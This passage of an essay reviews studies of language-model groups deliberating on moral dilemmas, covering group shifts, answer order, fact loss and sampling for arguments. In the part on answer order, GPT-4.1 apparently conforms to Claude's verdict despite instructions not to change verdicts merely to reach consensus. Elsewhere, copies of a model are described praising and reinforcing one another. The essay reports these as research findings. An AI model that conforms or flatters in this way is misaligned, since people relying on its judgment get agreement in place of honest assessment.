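The shift came from personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, where β was 0.59. This means that if half of the solo ratings reached a given point on the scale, about 64% of the group ratings would. Impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, showed no significant change. All six models shifted in the same direction, with estimates ranging from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

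Discussion moved the average rating, whereas averaging out random errors would only have gathered the ratings more closely around the solo average. Better arguments could have caused the shift, but so could copies of a model reinforcing one another's tendencies.

One published transcript looks more like reinforcement. Two copies of a model discussed a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children in experiments, and will kill both if the parent refuses to choose. Their 12 successive ratings of whether choosing is acceptable rose from 2 to 6 without ever falling, and their private ratings afterwards were 7 and 6. In most messages the copies praised earlier ones, and after the second round they largely repeated the same points about coercion and "moral resilience".

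The study cannot show that the exchange itself caused the shift, because a solo model wrote one argument while each group member wrote six messages and then a reflection. A model that reflected alone seven times might have shifted just as far, but Keshmirian and colleagues did not test this.

The direction of the shift also depended on the type of dilemma. In a separate set of dilemmas, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harm through inaction, while groups of Qwen2.5 became less accepting of harm through action. The reasons for the shifts are also unclear. According to the paper's text, groups became more impartial between people, but most of its estimates for individual models are negative.

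Human groups also tend to become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas. The change is an improvement only if the utilitarian verdict is correct, which the experiment could not test.

### Order, numbers and lost facts

The order in which models answer can affect how often they agree. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had different models debate the 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" that most divided commenters. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first verdicts simultaneously, they agreed on 66% of posts. When they answered in turn, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict at most 3.1% of the time in simultaneous debates, yet it appeared to conform to Claude's verdict when it answered second. The models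 were instructed not to change their verdicts merely to reach a consensus.

The number of opponents matters too. In another experiment by Wang and Koch, a model rated a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions, and rated it again. The two weaker models lost confidence roughly in proportion to the number of opponents. The five stronger models mostly kept their original rating unless all three copies opposed it, and three of them were most confident when one copy supported that rating and two opposed it. When all three copies opposed the original rating, its probability fell below one half in 41.5% of trials for the stronger models and 91.5% for the weaker ones. An assigned dissenter might therefore prevent a premature consensus, but the number of supporters is not a reason to hold a moral view.

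Agents can also lose relevant facts during discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts of a case and an initial stance, then let the agents discuss it for three rounds. On 710 disputed cases from Reddit, groups of GPT-4.1 stopped mentioning 54–65% of the facts that mattered most to the verdict, while groups of Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 stopped mentioning 22–23%. Agents may still remember facts they don't repeat, but that can't explain the whole loss, because on news topics GPT-4.1 lost 68% of the important facts through discussion and only 19% when its agents wrote for the same number of rounds without interacting.

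Although the agents started with different facts and stances, the group's majority matched the model's direct answer in 66–76% of the Reddit cases. Agreement among agents that started out opposed may therefore partly reflect the model's usual leaning.

Mixing models helped less than the paper suggests. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept about 60% of the important facts on news topics, compared with an average of 56% for single-model groups. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but not the facts. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of evidence, like the log that Park and colleagues' agents shared. On moral questions, such a log could preserve facts and objections, but it could not supply the measured progress that helped those agents.

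Consensus among models is a poor guide to how people would deliberate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that human groups discussing a logic puzzle reached full consensus 24–57% of the time, depending on how the researchers counted silent members and unsubmitted answers. The puzzle has a correct solution, so people would probably agree even less often on a disputed moral question.

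### Sampling for arguments

A vote can return a verdict only if it is the most common one, but a good argument is useful even if it appears in just one chain. Suppose 2% of short chains raise a particular objection. The chance that at least one of 63 chains contains it is

1 − 0.98⁶³ ≈ 72%.

A majority vote would discard the objection along with the rest of the reasoning. A reader who sees the objection can judge its merits without an answer key, as with the counterexample to maximizing average welfare.

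Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and voting accuracy the "identifiability gap". *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found such a gap among 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Guessing is less of a problem with written arguments because a reader can check the reasoning.

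Collecting more views is not enough by itself. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the coverage of viewpoints as

|M ∩ H| / |H|,

where M is the set of views the model produces and H is the set that people support or consider defensible. A model can raise this score by listing every view it can think of, including baseless ones, so the paper recommends also checking whether the views are well supported. If H has ten views and a model lists 30, including eight of the ten, its coverage is 80%, but 22 of its views are outside H. The result also depends on who decides what belongs in H. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to present several views that are socially acceptable at the time. In a society that accepted slavery, this standard might have excluded the case for abolition.

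Repeated sampling may also miss unusual views. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared human and model responses on creative tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a common object. On that task, model samples included close matches for 21% of the human responses at a temperature of 0.3 and 50% at 1.0, while an equally large second group of people matched 89%. The models mostly missed responses far from the typical ones, and each additional model contributed less. At the higher temperature, more of the models' responses were also unlike anything people had written. The study tested small open models and did not include moral tasks, but minority moral arguments could be just as hard to reach by sampling.

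Asking models directly for arguments may take less compute than waiting for the arguments to appear in verdicts, since Zhu and Lazar found that models can list most of the relevant considerations on request. Nine of the 63 units could go to short chains that list facts, reasons and objections under different wordings. The other 54 would go to three reflections of 18 units each, from different starting points or models. All three would receive the full list, but none would see another's verdict, which removes the pressure to conform. If they split two to one, the answer could explain where they disagreed instead of reporting only the majority verdict.

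The drawback is that each reflection is less than a third as long as one that used the whole budget, so it might stop before reaching an objection that takes many steps to find. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and the best split between lists and reflections probably varies with the question.
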